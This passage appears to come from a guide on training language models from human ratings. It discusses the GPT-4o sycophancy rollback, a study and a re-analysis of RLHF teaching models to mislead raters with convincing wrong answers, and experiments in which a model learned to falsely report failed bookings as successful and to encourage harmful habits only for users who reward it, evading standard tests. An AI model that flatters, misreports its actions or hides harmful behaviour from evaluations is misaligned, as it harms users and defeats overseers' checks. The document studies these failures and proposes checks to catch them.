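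Training each new reward model on the judgments from all rounds worked much better than using only some of them. Restarting from the SFT model in every round was also safe, whereas models that continued from an earlier round's result often failed to recover from early damage. These experiments used PPO and a model with only 410 million parameters, so they are only a rough guide for filtering or DPO. Still, the only drawback of keeping old judgments is longer training.

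### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

People often like to hear that they are right, so a model can win approval by agreeing with them. Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and found some evidence that RLHF contributes to this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it is less clear how much of this tendency was already present after pretraining.

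The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

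Adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.4 on the main signal but loses by 0.7 on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has less than about 36% of the weight, the honest answer has the higher total. Above that, with both signals unchanged, training favours the flattering answer.

OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

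OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release of a flattering model. Automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. In a trial, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. But such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test partly repeated the signal used in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were positive. It has since promised to test for flattery before each release, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good.

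### Convincing wrong answers

A careful reader can at least see when an answer is flattering. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong answers that careful readers miss. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

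| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after RLHF. The model that argued about stories invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazy.

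A later check of the code casts doubt on how general this is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Neither model could identify the right answers, so training could reward little except persuasive arguments.

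Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the other two settings. Wen and colleagues defend the missing context as realistic because people with little time cannot check a long source either.

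The original result therefore provides little evidence about RLHF when the reward model has access to the facts. But it is a useful warning about judgments made without the source, which can easily happen in practice. If raters cannot check an answer, training on their verdicts mostly teaches the model to produce answers that sound right.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to supervised training on ratings. They took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training, and trained it with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs up and down from users simulated by other language models. Preliminary tests with expert iteration, a method similar to filtered fine-tuning, gave similar results, so the problem does not seem to be specific to KTO.

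In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it. Both changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then changed the second task so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

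The remedies worked only in part. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests. Removing examples that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice.

The researchers chose tasks where they expected trouble, and they admit that some of the simulated users were unrealistic. The results show what can happen when ratings reward bad behaviour, but not how often real ratings reward it. The 2% finding is the most worrying because the bad behaviour can arise with only a few such users.

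### A checking procedure

The following steps would catch most of these problems. A developer should do the first before training and the others after every round.

1. Read at least 150 of the examples that will go into training, chosen at random, and some of those that the filter dropped. Look for anything the kept examples share besides quality, such as a stock opening, extra length or agreement with the user.
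2. Have new raters, who did not label the training data, compare the new model with the previous one and with the starting model. Use prompts from outside the training set, hide which model wrote which text, and provide the sources.
3. Report the raw win rate and the win rate at equal length.
4. Check facts separately, one claim at a time. Where the right answers are known, also measure how often raters approve wrong ones.
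5. Ask the same question as users with opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to suit the user.
6. Generate 20 outputs for each of several prompts and count how many differ in substance.

New raters matter because the old ones may have developed a shared habit, such as rewarding copied sentences. Giving experts a small part of the work with no time limit also helps. With 400 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is low enough to detect a large drop but not a small one.

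Checking facts separately can reveal what an overall rating hides, as the known answers did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

One simple measure of variety is the chance that two outputs for the same prompt are essentially the same. In the toy example, the chance that two random summaries are of the same type rises from 37% to about 91% after ten rounds of filtering. A sharp rise is acceptable for short factual summaries but not for poems.

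If quality falls between rounds, the developer can go back to the previous version and collect new judgments before continuing. When the developer picks the version with the best test results, those results slightly overstate its quality, so it helps to reserve some prompts for a final check.

### What the checks would miss

If a fault affects 2% of outputs, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. If it affects one in a thousand, the sample needs about 3,000 outputs for the same chance. If only certain users trigger the fault, the sample must also include prompts like theirs. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs on the kinds of prompts used in training, since general benchmarks may contain nothing similar.

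Reading the outputs helps only if the reader can recognise the fault. New raters may share the old raters' blind spots, and so may the developers, as Wen and colleagues point out about spot checks. If nobody on the team can tell right answers from wrong ones in a subject, the procedure can confirm that people like the model's answers but not that they are true.

None of the steps covers harm that appears later. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad decision may rate the answer highly today and regret the decision a year from now. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. To measure that, a developer has to ask the same people again after they have lived with the advice.
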